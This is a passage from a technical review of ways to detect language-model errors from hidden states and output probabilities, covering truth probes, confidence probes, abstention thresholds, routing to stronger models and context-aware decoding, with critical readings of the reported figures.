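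Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also found that CCS mostly agreed with principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the direction along which the differences between paired states vary most, without using consistency. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found out why by training probes on each half of the loss. On five datasets, the consistency term alone reached 60% to 70% accuracy, the confidence term alone 81% to 100%, and both together 87% to 100%. Along a direction in which the hidden states hardly vary, every probability is close to 0.5, so every pair adds up to about one and satisfies the consistency term automatically. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions along which the states vary more. CCS therefore works when truth is among the most prominent differences between the paired states.

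Schouten and Bloem measure consistency relative to how much the states vary along a direction. This turns the search into an eigenvalue problem with an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on a random starting point. On one dataset, CCS's accuracy varied between starting points with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. The new method is about as accurate as CCS, but it doesn't solve the problem of distinguishing truth from other prominent features.

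*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses that problem by grouping similar pairs and subtracting each group's average, which removes whatever distinguishes the groups. Other work adds logical tests. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) checks whether a CCS probe stays coherent when a statement is reversed, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that, on several topics, truth probes transferred better to statements joined by "and" than to those joined by "or". Such tests can rule out a feature like "Banana", but they are less useful for ruling out Alice's opinions, because a coherent character's opinions follow the same logical rules as the truth.

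*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes a 2025 successor to CCS that searches for logically consistent labels that the model can predict from one another. This method also depends on the concept being prominent in the model. It did no better than guessing when the task was to prefer poems that mentioned the sun.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of these methods. On public statements labelled separately for accuracy and political leaning, most methods found the political leaning even when prompted about accuracy. Other tests used training sets with few or no false examples, and sets that mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. No method, including probes trained with labels on an easier task, was reliable on any of the three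 challenges. Combining several methods helped only partly.

### Agreement within the network

DRIFT ("detecting representational inconsistencies for factual truthfulness") is a small transformer that reads one intermediate layer and is trained on answers that GPT-4o has marked right or wrong. Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) built it on the idea that middle layers contain signs of uncertainty that the last layers discard because those signs don't help predict the next token. Since DRIFT learns to judge correctness from a single layer and doesn't compare layers, it is a confidence probe, and the inconsistency in its name is a hypothesis about why it works.

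It can read the question alone, before the model answers, or the question and the answer together. These are its AUROCs for Qwen2.5 7B, with the best layer for each setting:

| Questions | DRIFT, question only | DRIFT, with answer | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.873 | 0.940 | 0.785 |
| NQ-Open (Google searches) | 0.833 | 0.884 | 0.802 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.822 | 0.871 | 0.741 |
| WebQuestions | 0.840 | 0.877 | 0.807 |

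DRIFT outperformed the other methods tested in 10 of 12 cases across three models and four datasets. The comparison favours DRIFT because it uses correctness labels, which semantic entropy doesn't need. When DRIFT was trained on one dataset and tested on another, with the layer fixed, its AUROC was mostly between 0.72 and 0.88 for questions alone, and between 0.75 and 0.93 with answers. Middle layers were more useful than the last one in all three models. This fits the hypothesis that layers disagree, but information can be easier to read from middle layers even when no layers disagree.

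Bhatnagar and colleagues also designed a router around DRIFT. The model starts answering while DRIFT scores the question. If the estimated risk is low, the user gets the answer without delay. If it is high, the system passes the question to a stronger model or to one that can search for documents. The extra wait is then shorter than the time it takes to generate one token.

The paper doesn't test this router with a second model. It reports only Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on the trivia questions left after DRIFT rejects the riskiest ones. Accuracy rises from 85.7% on all questions to 91.6% on the safest 80% and 97.7% on the safest 40%. But the paper's label counts give the same model an accuracy of 56.7% on TriviaQA. The reported area under the curve, 0.875, is also inconsistent with these results, which imply about 0.94 or more if accuracy keeps rising as more questions are rejected. DRIFT's ranking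 may still be good, but these percentages are not reliable estimates of what a router would achieve.

Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) compared layers in *MICE for CATs*, using models that wrote commands for software tools. They applied the model's output step to each layer's hidden states to get a preliminary version of the command, then measured its similarity to the final one. A small classifier combined these similarities with the command's probability. For Llama 3 8B, this reduced the calibration error from 0.184 for the raw probability to 0.037, but recalibrating the probability alone reduced it to 0.039. The similarities helped more with deciding which commands to run when a wrong one would do serious harm.

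Hidden states also form a path from token to token. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in One Round*, propose that this path is smooth when a model is confident and irregular when it isn't. The simplest of their measurements is the length of each step:

Δ(t) = ‖h(t) − h(t−1)‖

Decision trees use 70 numbers to estimate whether the answer is correct. These numbers describe the average and variance of the steps, the distance from start to end, the frequencies at which the states fluctuate and the distances between all pairs of states.

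The answers came from GPT-4o, which doesn't reveal its hidden states, so Yang and colleagues ran the text through BERT, an older and much smaller model. The path therefore describes how BERT processes the finished text, and can't show whether GPT-4o's own computation was stable. The AUROCs were low:

| Dataset | Path only | Text embedding only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (general claims) | 0.573 | 0.682 | 0.683 |
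| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.460 | 0.255 | 0.335 |
| WikiBio (biographies) | 0.543 | 0.683 | 0.686 |

Adding the path to a text embedding, a vector that summarises the meaning of a text, raised the AUROC by at most 0.003 on FEVER and WikiBio. On SciFact, all three scores were worse than chance. These figures mainly show that the path signal is weak, although Yang and colleagues describe it as robust across subjects.

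### When the same false answer comes every time

Answers that contradict each other can't all be true. If a model is asked ten times what year an event happened, and gives one year six times, another three times and a third once, at most six of its answers are right. Disagreement between samples therefore limits how accurate they can be, but agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because ten matching answers may all be wrong.

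Tan and colleagues measured the consequences on science and trivia questions with four models. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 samples all had the same false meaning, and tested detectors separately on these errors and on errors that varied. The ranges of AUROC were:

| Detector | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
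| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy can do worse than chance here because these errors have zero entropy, the lowest possible value, while some correct answers vary between samples. If 80% of correct answers also had zero entropy, they would tie with the errors, the other 20% would be ranked as more likely to be wrong than the errors, and the AUROC would be 0.4. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy has the same weakness, which gets worse as its predictions become more accurate.

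Probes trained on correctness still detected some signal, but the table may overstate how well they work. All the errors in their training data for this test were self-consistent, so the probes could have learned that unusually stable answers are more likely to be wrong. That rule would make predictions worse on ordinary data, where unstable answers are more likely to be wrong.

Bhatnagar and colleagues write that DRIFT can't detect systematic errors caused by false training data. This may be slightly too pessimistic, because DRIFT, like Tan and colleagues' probes, reads one well-chosen layer and learns from labels. But comparing layers won't help if every layer favours the same false year. The path signal is even less promising, because "1975" and "1976" would probably produce almost the same path through BERT.

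CCS doesn't depend on samples, and the misleading prompts showed that its answers can differ from the model's outputs. But its loss can be as low for a misconception as for a fact. If the probe gives a false statement a probability of 0.99 and its negation 0.01, the loss is 0.0001. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested CCS with Chinchilla on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions. They found that accuracy was poor under a standard prompt and improved when the prompt asked for literal interpretation. Without labels, an operator would have no principled way to choose between the two prompts.

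Checking such an answer therefore requires information from elsewhere. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) tests the model on neighbouring facts, such as who chaired Thompson's committee in 1975. Correct answers suggest that the original answer belongs to a coherent body of knowledge, but someone has to know the neighbouring facts to tell whether the model's answers are correct.

A second model is another option, because models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues ran each answer through a second model, trained a probe on that model's hidden states and took a weighted average of its score and the score from the original model's probe. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93 when training and test questions came from the same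 dataset. In one comparison, Qwen2.5 72B was the second model for science answers written by the 7B model, and the weights that worked best on validation questions were 1 for the 72B model's probe and 0 for the 7B model's.

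## Using a signal to answer, abstain or pass the question on

The simplest way to act on a signal is to compare it with a threshold. If the score is high enough, the system gives the model's answer. Otherwise it can hedge the answer, refuse, spend more computation on the question, or pass it to a stronger model or a person. The language model stays the same, so an operator can move the threshold at any time without retraining. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this approach to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule for balancing classification errors against the penalty for rejecting a case.

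### Coverage and error

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a system that can abstain by its coverage, the share of questions it answers, and its selective risk, the average loss on those questions. If each wrong answer has a loss of 1, selective risk is the error rate among the answered questions.

Suppose a model has answered ten questions. Its six correct answers score 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.80, 0.71 and 0.55, and its four wrong ones score 0.86, 0.62, 0.38 and 0.20.

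| Threshold | Answers given | Wrong | Coverage | Error among answers given | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0% | 3 |
| 0.85 | 4 | 1 | 40% | 25% | 3 |
| 0.70 | 6 | 1 | 60% | 17% | 1 |
| 0.50 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% | 0 |
| none | 10 | 4 | 100% | 40% | 0 |

Lowering the threshold usually raises both coverage and the error rate among the answers given. Lowering it from 0.85 to 0.70, however, raises coverage and reduces the error rate, because the wrong answer at 0.86 is given at both thresholds and the lower one adds two correct answers.

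An error rate does not show how many questions a system declined. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares methods at the same coverage and summarises each by the area under its risk-coverage curve, where lower is better.

### Setting the threshold

If the score is a calibrated probability p that the answer is correct, the costs determine the threshold. Let U₊ be the benefit of giving a correct answer instead of withholding it, and U₋ the benefit of withholding a wrong answer instead of giving it. Giving the answer is better when p · U₊ > (1 − p) · U₋, which means

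p > U₋ / (U₊ + U₋)

If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −4 and abstaining scores 0, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 0.8. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) derives this rule. If a signal gives every correct answer 0.75 and every wrong one 0.25, a threshold of 0.5 lets through all the correct answers and none of the wrong ones, but a threshold of 0.9 lets through no answers.

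They also measured how much of the best possible benefit each signal achieved, averaged over all thresholds and six models. For commands to software tools, their best classifier on hidden states reached 0.88, compared with 0.78 for recalibrated token probabilities. For multiple-choice questions the figures were 0.83 and 0.79, and for summaries of scientific papers 0.78 and 0.77.

An operator can also use labelled answers to choose the threshold. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) estimates the error rate at each threshold, adds a margin for sampling error, and picks the most permissive threshold that still meets the target error rate. With high probability, the error rate stays below the target if later questions resemble the labelled ones.

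*Available Guardrails* (2026) reports how a threshold performs when conditions change after it is set. When requests outside the system's scope rose to 30% of traffic, the old threshold's precision fell to 0.753. Reweighting the labelled data to match the new mix restored precision to 0.935, but coverage was then only 45.5%. Changes in the outcomes of the same inputs were harder to handle. With a 5% change of this kind, recalibrating on new labels restored precision to 0.913 but reduced coverage by about half. With a 10% change, the recalibrated system declined every request.

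### When a flag pays

Some systems show a doubtful claim with a warning instead of withholding it. Abbas and colleagues give a rule for when such flags are worthwhile. Let a false flag cost 1 and a missed bad claim cost c. If the system flags a share b of all claims, and a share P of those flags is correct, then

gain = b · [P · c − (1 − P)] = b · [P · (1 + c) − 1]

The gain is positive only if the precision P exceeds 1/(1 + c). This threshold is 1/2 when a missed claim and a false flag are equally harmful, 1/4 when a missed claim is three times as harmful, and 1/6 when it is five times as harmful. Because P is an average over all the flags, the total gain can be positive even though the least certain flags reduce it.

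Precision depends on how common bad claims are as well as on the detector. If a share π of claims is bad, and the detector flags a share t of the bad ones and f of the good ones, flagging pays when

t / f > (1 − π) / (c · π)

Qwen2.5 7B made 8.2% of its claims from memory. If false alarms and misses are equally bad, a detector would have to flag those claims at more than 11 times the rate of the others to be worth using. For the smallest Qwen model, which made 1.2% of its claims from memory, the ratio would have to exceed 80. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee ratios this large.

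Abbas and colleagues tested the rule with their best output-side signal, the change in entropy when the passages are removed. They ranked claims by this signal, flagged the top of the ranking, and counted how many claims were then presented honestly as to their source. When a wrong flag counted as much as a missed one, flagging didn't help on any of the six models at any flagging budget. Precision peaked at 0.45, for Qwen2.5 14B, below the 0.5 needed for flagging to help.

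Weighting the two errors equally is probably too strict, since a missed claim misleads the reader about its source, while a false flag only prompts someone to check a sound citation. When a miss counted three times as much as a false flag, the total weighted error fell by 32.1% for Qwen2.5 14B, 7.4% for the 1.5B model and 2.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, and didn't fall for the other three models. The largest reduction was 46%, for Qwen2.5 14B, when a miss counted five times as much as a false flag and 35% of all claims were flagged.

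Some of that 46% may not be due to the detector. Abbas and colleagues attribute this model's higher precision to its base rate, which they put at one claim in five. (The rate is 13.3% if one also counts answers that repeated the planted value but objected to it.) With a base rate of one in five and a ratio of 5 to 1, flagging every claim would already reduce the cost by 20%.

The experiment also specified which value in the answer the detector should check, information that a detector in real use would not have. When the detector had to scan all the numbers in an answer from Qwen2.5 7B, its AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.668. A probe on hidden states might rank claims better, but it would have to pass the same break-even point.

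### Automating the confident answers

In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) tested a gate that acts on answers with confidence scores above a threshold and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The auxiliary network is a linear probe with 2,305 learned values. Its input is the final-layer hidden state at the last token of the answer, taken from a frozen 2-billion-parameter model, Gemma 2 2B. Fitting the probe took less than two minutes once the hidden states were available.

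The training questions came almost entirely from SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given paragraph. A program marked an answer correct if it contained a reference answer or overlapped closely with one. The language model answered 81% of 10,705 held-out questions correctly. Alves and Vermeersch then tested how many answers they could automate with each signal if 95% of those had to be correct. They repeated the test on six other sets of questions about passages, including biomedical abstracts and film plots, without refitting the probe.

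| Signal | AUROC | Coverage at 95% accuracy | AUROC, new datasets | Coverage at 95%, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the hidden state | 0.88 | 62.1% | 0.82 | 20.7% |
| Random forest on the text | 0.80 | 22.7% | 0.73 | 0.3% |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.80 | 15.4% | 0.73 | 0.3% |
| Same model as judge | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.69 | 0.0% |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.57 | 0.0% | 0.60 | 0.0% |

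A modest lead in AUROC became a large lead in coverage. AUROC averages over the whole ranking, but coverage at a strict accuracy target depends on the highest-ranked answers, where the other signals still included too many errors. The two prompted signals also left few places to set a threshold, because across all the held-out answers the judge gave only 13 different scores and the stated confidence took only 8 values.

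When the probe decided which answers to send to reviewers, about 3% of all answers were wrong but accepted automatically. Of the answers sent to reviewers, 43% were wrong, compared with 19% of the whole workload, so reviewers spent their time on answers that were more likely to need correcting. The threshold was 0.53, although 95% of the accepted answers were correct. The probe was underconfident, with a calibration error of 0.22, partly because its training gave correct answers less weight. Rescaling the scores reduced the calibration error to 0.006.

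Choosing the threshold on some of the held-out answers and testing it on the rest left coverage almost unchanged, at 61.9%. On the new datasets, the ranking held up better than the threshold. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the share of accepted answers that were correct fell from 95% to 88%. The 20.7% in the table is a best case, because it requires a new threshold, which Alves and Vermeersch chose on the same answers they tested it on. The language model was also less accurate on these datasets, at 65%, which makes any strict target harder to meet.

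The result is strongest for questions whose answer is in the prompt. On the 164 questions from TruthfulQA, which come without a passage, the probe's AUROC was 0.62, and the sample was too small to tell whether it did better or worse than the other signals. The judge was the same 2-billion-parameter model, so a stronger judge might do much better. Both researchers work for Egen AI, a consulting company that funded the study, and their code isn't public.

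### Passing the question on

A gate can also pass a question to a more expensive method. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses probes on the hidden state before the model generates an answer to route mathematics and programming tasks between models. The router that Bhatnagar and colleagues designed around DRIFT follows the same principle.

*HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines several thresholds in one system for models that run locally. The model first answers directly. If a probe on the finished answer gives a low score, the model reasons step by step and answers again. If the score is still low, the system passes the question to a person. On medical exam questions, a 4-billion-parameter model got 78.8% right in 9.8 seconds when it answered directly and 86.2% in 81 seconds when it always reasoned first. With the probe deciding, it got 85.7% in 33 seconds.

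Passing 8.7% of these questions to a person removed 32% of the remaining errors. About 53% of the questions passed on would therefore have had wrong answers, just above the break-even point if passing on a right answer is as bad as giving a wrong one. Bad answers were about as common here as answers from memory were for Qwen2.5 14B, so the difference comes mainly from a better signal. But the language model wasn't frozen, and fine-tuning it to make its states easier to read had raised the probe's AUROC by 0.12.

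### Routing in speech models

A duplex speech model can listen and talk at the same time, so it has to decide when to start speaking. It may commit to a wrong answer if it starts at once, but always consulting a stronger model means a long wait on every question. In *Local or Escalate?*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) placed a gate at the point where the model switches from listening to speaking.

The speech model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, has 9 billion parameters and stayed frozen. A logistic probe reads three vectors from layer 22 of 36: the latest hidden state, an average over the most recent states and an average over the input. The probe was trained on 5,228 questions, which a language model labelled by judging whether the speech model's own answer was adequate. When the predicted risk of failure is high, the system says it needs a moment to check, sends a transcript to GPT-5.5 with web search,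 and reads the reply aloud in its own voice.

The middle rows of the table below show the results for three thresholds on 240 mixed questions. The second-to-last column shows the accuracy expected from passing on the same number of questions at random.

| Questions sent on | Accuracy | Mean wait | Random choice | Gain from the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42.1% | 1.08 s | – | – |
| 8.3% | 48.8% | 2.15 s | 45.2% | 3.5 points |
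| 28.3% | 60.0% | 4.67 s | 52.7% | 7.3 points |
| 50.0% | 69.2% | 5.95 s | 60.8% | 8.3 points |
| 100% | 79.6% | 8.68 s | – | – |

Most of the 27.1-point gain therefore comes from having GPT-5.5 answer half the questions. The probe's choice of which half adds 8.3 points. On four outside sets of spoken questions, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 83.2%, and the probe's choice accounted for 7.1 points of that rise. The method also worked on a second speech model after refitting, though only in a replay of saved sessions.

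The next-token distribution was almost useless for predicting failures at this point, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58 for its entropy and its highest probability. On the outside questions, the entropy scored 0.545 and the probe 0.775. On the 240 mixed questions, they scored 0.506 and 0.845. The hidden states clearly contain information that the current next-token distribution doesn't show, but the comparison favors the probe because the distribution covers only the first token of an answer.

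In a harder comparison, the probe outperformed GPT-5.4 mini, which read a transcript and estimated whether a small model would fail. On the same sessions of outside questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.783 and GPT-5.4 mini's was 0.722. In live use, accuracy was 80.8% with the probe's choices and 77.3% with GPT-5.4 mini's. On questions that the speech model answered itself in both systems, the wait was 0.64 seconds shorter with the probe, but the average wait over all questions was the same.

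The probe was most useful where the model lacked knowledge. On questions about obscure subjects, its AUROC was 0.863, compared with 0.701 for GPT-5.4 mini. On TruthfulQA, both scored about 0.69. These results are consistent with the probe mainly detecting whether the model can recall something about the subject. The probe was no better than chance at predicting slips in multi-step reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.47.

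A good ranking also didn't help when the threshold was too high. In one set of school mathematics problems, the speech model made five errors that GPT-5.5 could have corrected. The probe gave them higher risk scores than most of the problems the model solved, but their scores were at most 0.50 and the threshold was 0.55, so the system sent none of them on.

In a small blind study, 13 people held 16 pairs of conversations, with the gate on in one conversation of each pair and off in the other. They preferred the gated system in nine pairs and the ungated one in three. The gate clearly helped only on questions that needed current information, where people preferred the gated system in six of nine pairs and the ungated one in none. On simple facts, they preferred each system in three pairs.

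### A sidecar that failed on new prompts

In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, Sadasivan (2026) tried to use a probe to make a model hedge. Gemma 4 E2B, a model with about 2.3 billion effective parameters, answered 100 questions about French cooking. For each question, another model had listed three to five facts that a good answer should contain, and an answer counted as correct if it covered at least half of them. The model stated 91.4% of its correct answers confidently, but also 90.5% of its wrong ones.

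The proposed remedy was a "sidecar", a logistic probe on the frozen model's last-layer hidden state at the final token of the answer. If the probe's score was low, the system would put a hedge in front of the answer. Sadasivan required an AUROC of at least 0.63 on new prompts, and a rate of confident statements at least 15 percentage points lower for wrong answers than for correct ones. An earlier part of the project had produced large gains that disappeared on re-examination, so the sidecar had to go through five checks:

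1. **Cross-validation.** Sadasivan trained the probe on part of the 100 answers and tested it on the rest, in five rotations. The AUROC was 0.683 and the difference in confident statements was 34 points, so the sidecar passed.
2. **New prompts.** A different model wrote 193 new cooking prompts. The AUROC fell to 0.516, and the best difference was 4 points.
3. **Other labels.** Probes for factual accuracy on a second scale, appropriate hedging, teaching style, self-checking and completeness had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.52 on the new prompts.
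4. **More layers.** Averaging the last four layers raised the AUROC to 0.557 and the difference to 13 points, which was still too low.
5. **A second model.** On SmolLM2 1.7B, the best AUROC was 0.519.

Sadasivan's explanation is that the final hidden state in models of this size encodes "stylistic closure", meaning that a long, confident cooking answer has just ended. Correct and wrong answers both end this way, and in a check of ten answers the two could not be told apart by style. The explanation fits the results, but none of the five checks tests it directly.

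The new prompts also had harder questions or stricter checklists than the old ones, since Gemma's share of correct answers fell from 58% to 28.5% and SmolLM2's from 56% to 4.7%. The second check therefore measured transfer to this harder test as well as overfitting to 100 examples. The fourth check included only the last four layers, although middle layers have often worked better in other studies. The fifth check adds little, because SmolLM2 gave only nine correct answers, so its AUROC is uncertain by roughly 0.2 in either direction.

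Sadasivan limits the conclusion to models of up to about 2.3 billion parameters, linear probes and one subject, with answers marked by a language model. Model size can't be the whole explanation. Alves and Vermeersch's probe was also linear, read the same position in a model of about the same size, and kept an AUROC of 0.82 on datasets it wasn't trained on. Their probe was trained on about 750 times as many examples, and its labels came from short answers that a program could check against a reference.

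## Using a signal to mix and reweight next-token probabilities

A signal can be used to change the probabilities from which the model picks each token, as well as to apply a threshold to the finished answer. Mixing averages two next-token distributions, contrast exaggerates the difference between them, and reweighting multiplies each candidate token's probability by a score.

Suppose a passage gives 1976 as the year Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman, but the model favors 1975 from memory. To keep the arithmetic short, this example treats each year as one token and ignores all other tokens. With the passage in the prompt, the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to 1976 and 0.1 to 1975. Without the passage, it assigns them 0.2 and 0.8. The formulas below call these distributions p(context) and p(memory), although p(context) can also reflect the model's memory.

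### Mixing the passage with memory

p = λ · p(context) + (1 − λ) · p(memory)

With λ = 0.7, the probability of 1976 is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, which leaves 0.31 for 1975. The most probable year switches from 1975 to 1976 as λ rises past 0.43. The mixed probability always lies between the two original ones, so no λ can take 1976 below 0.2 or above 0.9. This limits the damage from a false passage, but it also weakens the effect of a true one. At λ = 0.7, a model that samples from the mixture writes 1975 in 31% of cases, compared with 10% if it samples from p(context) alone.

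See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, predicted such a weight at every word. Their pointer-generator network summarises news articles. It is a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer. One distribution covers a fixed vocabulary of 50,000 words, and the other copies words from the article in proportion to the attention they receive:

g = σ(u · c + v · s + w · x + b)

P(word) = g · P(vocabulary) + (1 − g) · (attention on that word in the article)

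The switch g reads three vectors: an attention-weighted summary of the article (c), the network's current hidden state (s) and the vector of the previous word (x). It has 1,153 learned parameters, compared with 21.5 million in the rest of the network. The switch and the network train together on the ordinary next-word loss, so nobody has to label words as copied or generated. ROUGE-1, a measure of the words shared with a reference summary, rose from 31.3 to 36.4. Part of the gain probably comes from names outside the vocabulary. P(vocabulary) is zero for these names, so a product would also be zero, but a sum can still give them a high probability.

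A weight trained this way can come to favor one distribution too heavily. Boutkan (2019) notes in *Point-less* that pointer-generators introduce few new words at test time, and suggests that they learn to copy early in training and leave the generator undertrained.

In a nearest-neighbour language model, p(context) comes from a store that pairs every token of some text with the vector the language model computed just before that token. To predict a new token, the system finds the 1,024 stored vectors closest to the current one and gives more probability to tokens whose vectors are closer. On Wikipedia text, mixing with a fixed λ lowered perplexity from 18.66 to 16.65. (Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability of the actual next token, so lower is better.) But He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021) found in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models* that mixing made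 the actual next token less probable 61% of the time.

They therefore trained a small MLP to predict λ for each token, with the language model frozen. It reads the current vector, the entropy and highest probability of the next-token distribution, and counts of how often the last few words occurred in the training text and how many different words followed them. Training maximises

log p(actual next token) − a · λ

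averaged over tokens. The penalty a · λ pushes the weight towards zero where the store doesn't help, so the system can skip the lookup. With half the lookups skipped, perplexity was 16.67 and the system processed 530 tokens per second instead of 277. The learned weight thus brought speed at nearly the same accuracy, not better predictions.

He and colleagues also trained the network to classify which distribution gave the actual token more probability, but this worked about as well as skipping lookups at random. The slope of log p with respect to λ suggests a reason:

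(p(context) − p(memory)) / p

The likelihood loss gives a token more influence when the two probabilities differ greatly relative to their mixture, whereas a yes/no label is the same for probabilities of 0.31 and 0.30 as for 0.9 and 0.01.

Later systems base the weight λ on other inputs. *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?* (2022) sets λ by how similar the retrieved text is to the current text, which improved perplexity by about 4%. *Parallel Causal Associative Fields* (2026) calculates λ from the hidden state alone with a two-layer MLP and sets it to zero when the memory store returns nothing.

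Training on next-token likelihood teaches a network which distribution predicts the training text better. If every passage in training is accurate, this training does not teach the network to recognize when a passage is false.

### Contrasting the passage with memory

Context-aware decoding (CAD), which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024, also runs the model with and without the passage, but it pushes the result away from memory. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, write it as

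q ∝ p(context) · [p(context) / p(memory)]^α

where ∝ means that one rescales the results to sum to one. At strength α = 1, 1976 gets 0.9² / 0.2 = 4.05 and 1975 gets 0.1² / 0.8 = 0.0125. After rescaling, these are about 0.997 and 0.003.

Jiang and colleagues show that CAD belongs to a family with a single setting, τ:

q ∝ p(memory)^(1−τ) · p(context)^τ

This family gives the memory distribution at τ = 0, the context distribution at τ = 1, and CAD with strength α at τ = 1 + α. Between 0 and 1 it blends the two distributions, but the result is not exactly an average. In the example, τ = 0.7 gives 1976 a probability of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for the mixture. When τ is above 1, the memory distribution has a negative exponent, so a token loses more the more probable it was without the passage.

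This can do harm even when both sources are right. Suppose the model already knows that the answer is 1976 and gives it 0.99 without the passage, while everything else stays the same:

| Method | Probability of 1976 if memory gives it 0.2 | Probability of 1976 if memory gives it 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Context alone | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mixture, λ = 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Contrast, α = 1 | 0.997 | 0.45 |

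In the last column, the passage slightly lowers the probability of 1976, from 0.99 to 0.9. Contrast amplifies this drop so much that 1975 becomes the more probable year. If the passage is false and memory is right, the middle column shows the probability of an error, and contrast makes that error almost certain.

Contrast also changes the probability of the token that ends an answer. Jiang and colleagues found that strong contrast made Qwen2.5 7B stop early, so that "Greenland shark" became "Greenland", while Llama 3 8B kept generating text long after giving the answer. Mistral 7B produced strings of underscores and fragments of web pages.

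The harm is smaller when the prompt and strength suit the task. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accept or Repair*, tuned several methods on separate questions and tested them on six models. Some passages contradicted well-known facts, and an answer counted as right if it followed the passage. The ordinary passages were true. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, added another method to the same baseline runs:

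| Method | Counterfactual passages | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling with the passage | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| CAD | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| AdaCAD (adaptive strength) | 63.4 | 74.8 |
| Two contrasts (*Two Views, Two Strengths*) | 67.4 | 75.5 |
| Check, then contrast (*Accept or Repair*) | 72.8 | 77.0 |

On ordinary passages, CAD wrongly answered 7.1% of the questions that plain sampling had answered correctly. But it processed only 18% more tokens than sampling, because a question without its passage is short.

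The method with two contrasts starts from the fact that removing a passage usually changes the instruction as well, from "answer using the passage" to "answer the question". It separates the two changes:

score = log p + γ₁ · (log p − log p₁) + γ₂ · (log p − log p₂)

Here p comes from the full prompt, p₁ from a prompt that tells the model to ignore the passage, and p₂ from a prompt with an unrelated passage. Swapping the passage changed the log-probability of the sampled tokens by a median of 22 times as much as reversing the instruction did. But the instruction mattered mainly when the passage conflicted with the model's memory. Its median effect was 59% smaller on ordinary passages, while the passage's effect was 31% smaller. The method can therefore give the instruction contrast more weight (γ₁ = 1) than the passage contrast (γ₂ = 0.5), with less risk to answers that are the same in both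 sources. It made 3.7% of the right answers on ordinary passages wrong, about half as many as CAD did.

### Setting the strength at each token

AdaCAD replaces CAD's fixed α with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). In the example with conflicting years, the divergence is 0.40 and 1976 gets a probability of 0.97. When memory agrees, the divergence is 0.03 and 1976 gets 0.89, so AdaCAD avoids the reversal that CAD causes.

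The divergence shows that the sources disagree but not which of them is right. Adaptive regime routing (ARR), the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, also compares the highest probability in each distribution:

τ = 1 + divergence, if the highest probability is greater with the passage

τ = 1 − divergence, otherwise

ARR can therefore move towards memory, which CAD and AdaCAD cannot. To test it, Jiang and colleagues asked each model every question in three wordings without a passage, and kept the facts that it got right or wrong every time. Llama 3 8B's shares of exactly correct answers were:

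| Method | Passage right, memory wrong | Passage wrong, memory right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token, with passage | 59.5% | 4.5% | 64.8% |
| CAD | 21.8% | 0.8% | 21.3% |
| AdaCAD | 51.5% | 3.3% | 48.5% |
| ARR | 75.0% | 33.3% | 76.8% |

CAD's scores are low partly because the exact-match rule counts an answer that runs on as wrong. ARR also did best on Llama 3 8B. On the other three models, it answered correctly only 16% to 23% of the time when the passage was false, and it lost 2 to 4 points when the passage was right and the model's memory was wrong. On Natural Questions, a set of Google searches with accurate passages, its score for Qwen2.5 7B fell from 60.4% to 48.4%.

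Most false passages still determine the model's answer because of the gate. A model can copy a false year with great confidence. In the running example, the highest probability is 0.9 with the passage and 0.8 without it, so ARR amplifies the passage's influence whether or not the passage is true.

Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, combine more of these output signals: the divergence, the change in entropy when the passage is added, and the gap between the two most probable tokens. They report that the method raised Llama 3 8B's average accuracy from 60.4% to 71.7%. When Jiang and colleagues reran CoCoA on a partly different set of tests, it lowered the same model's average from 35.4% to 23.5%.

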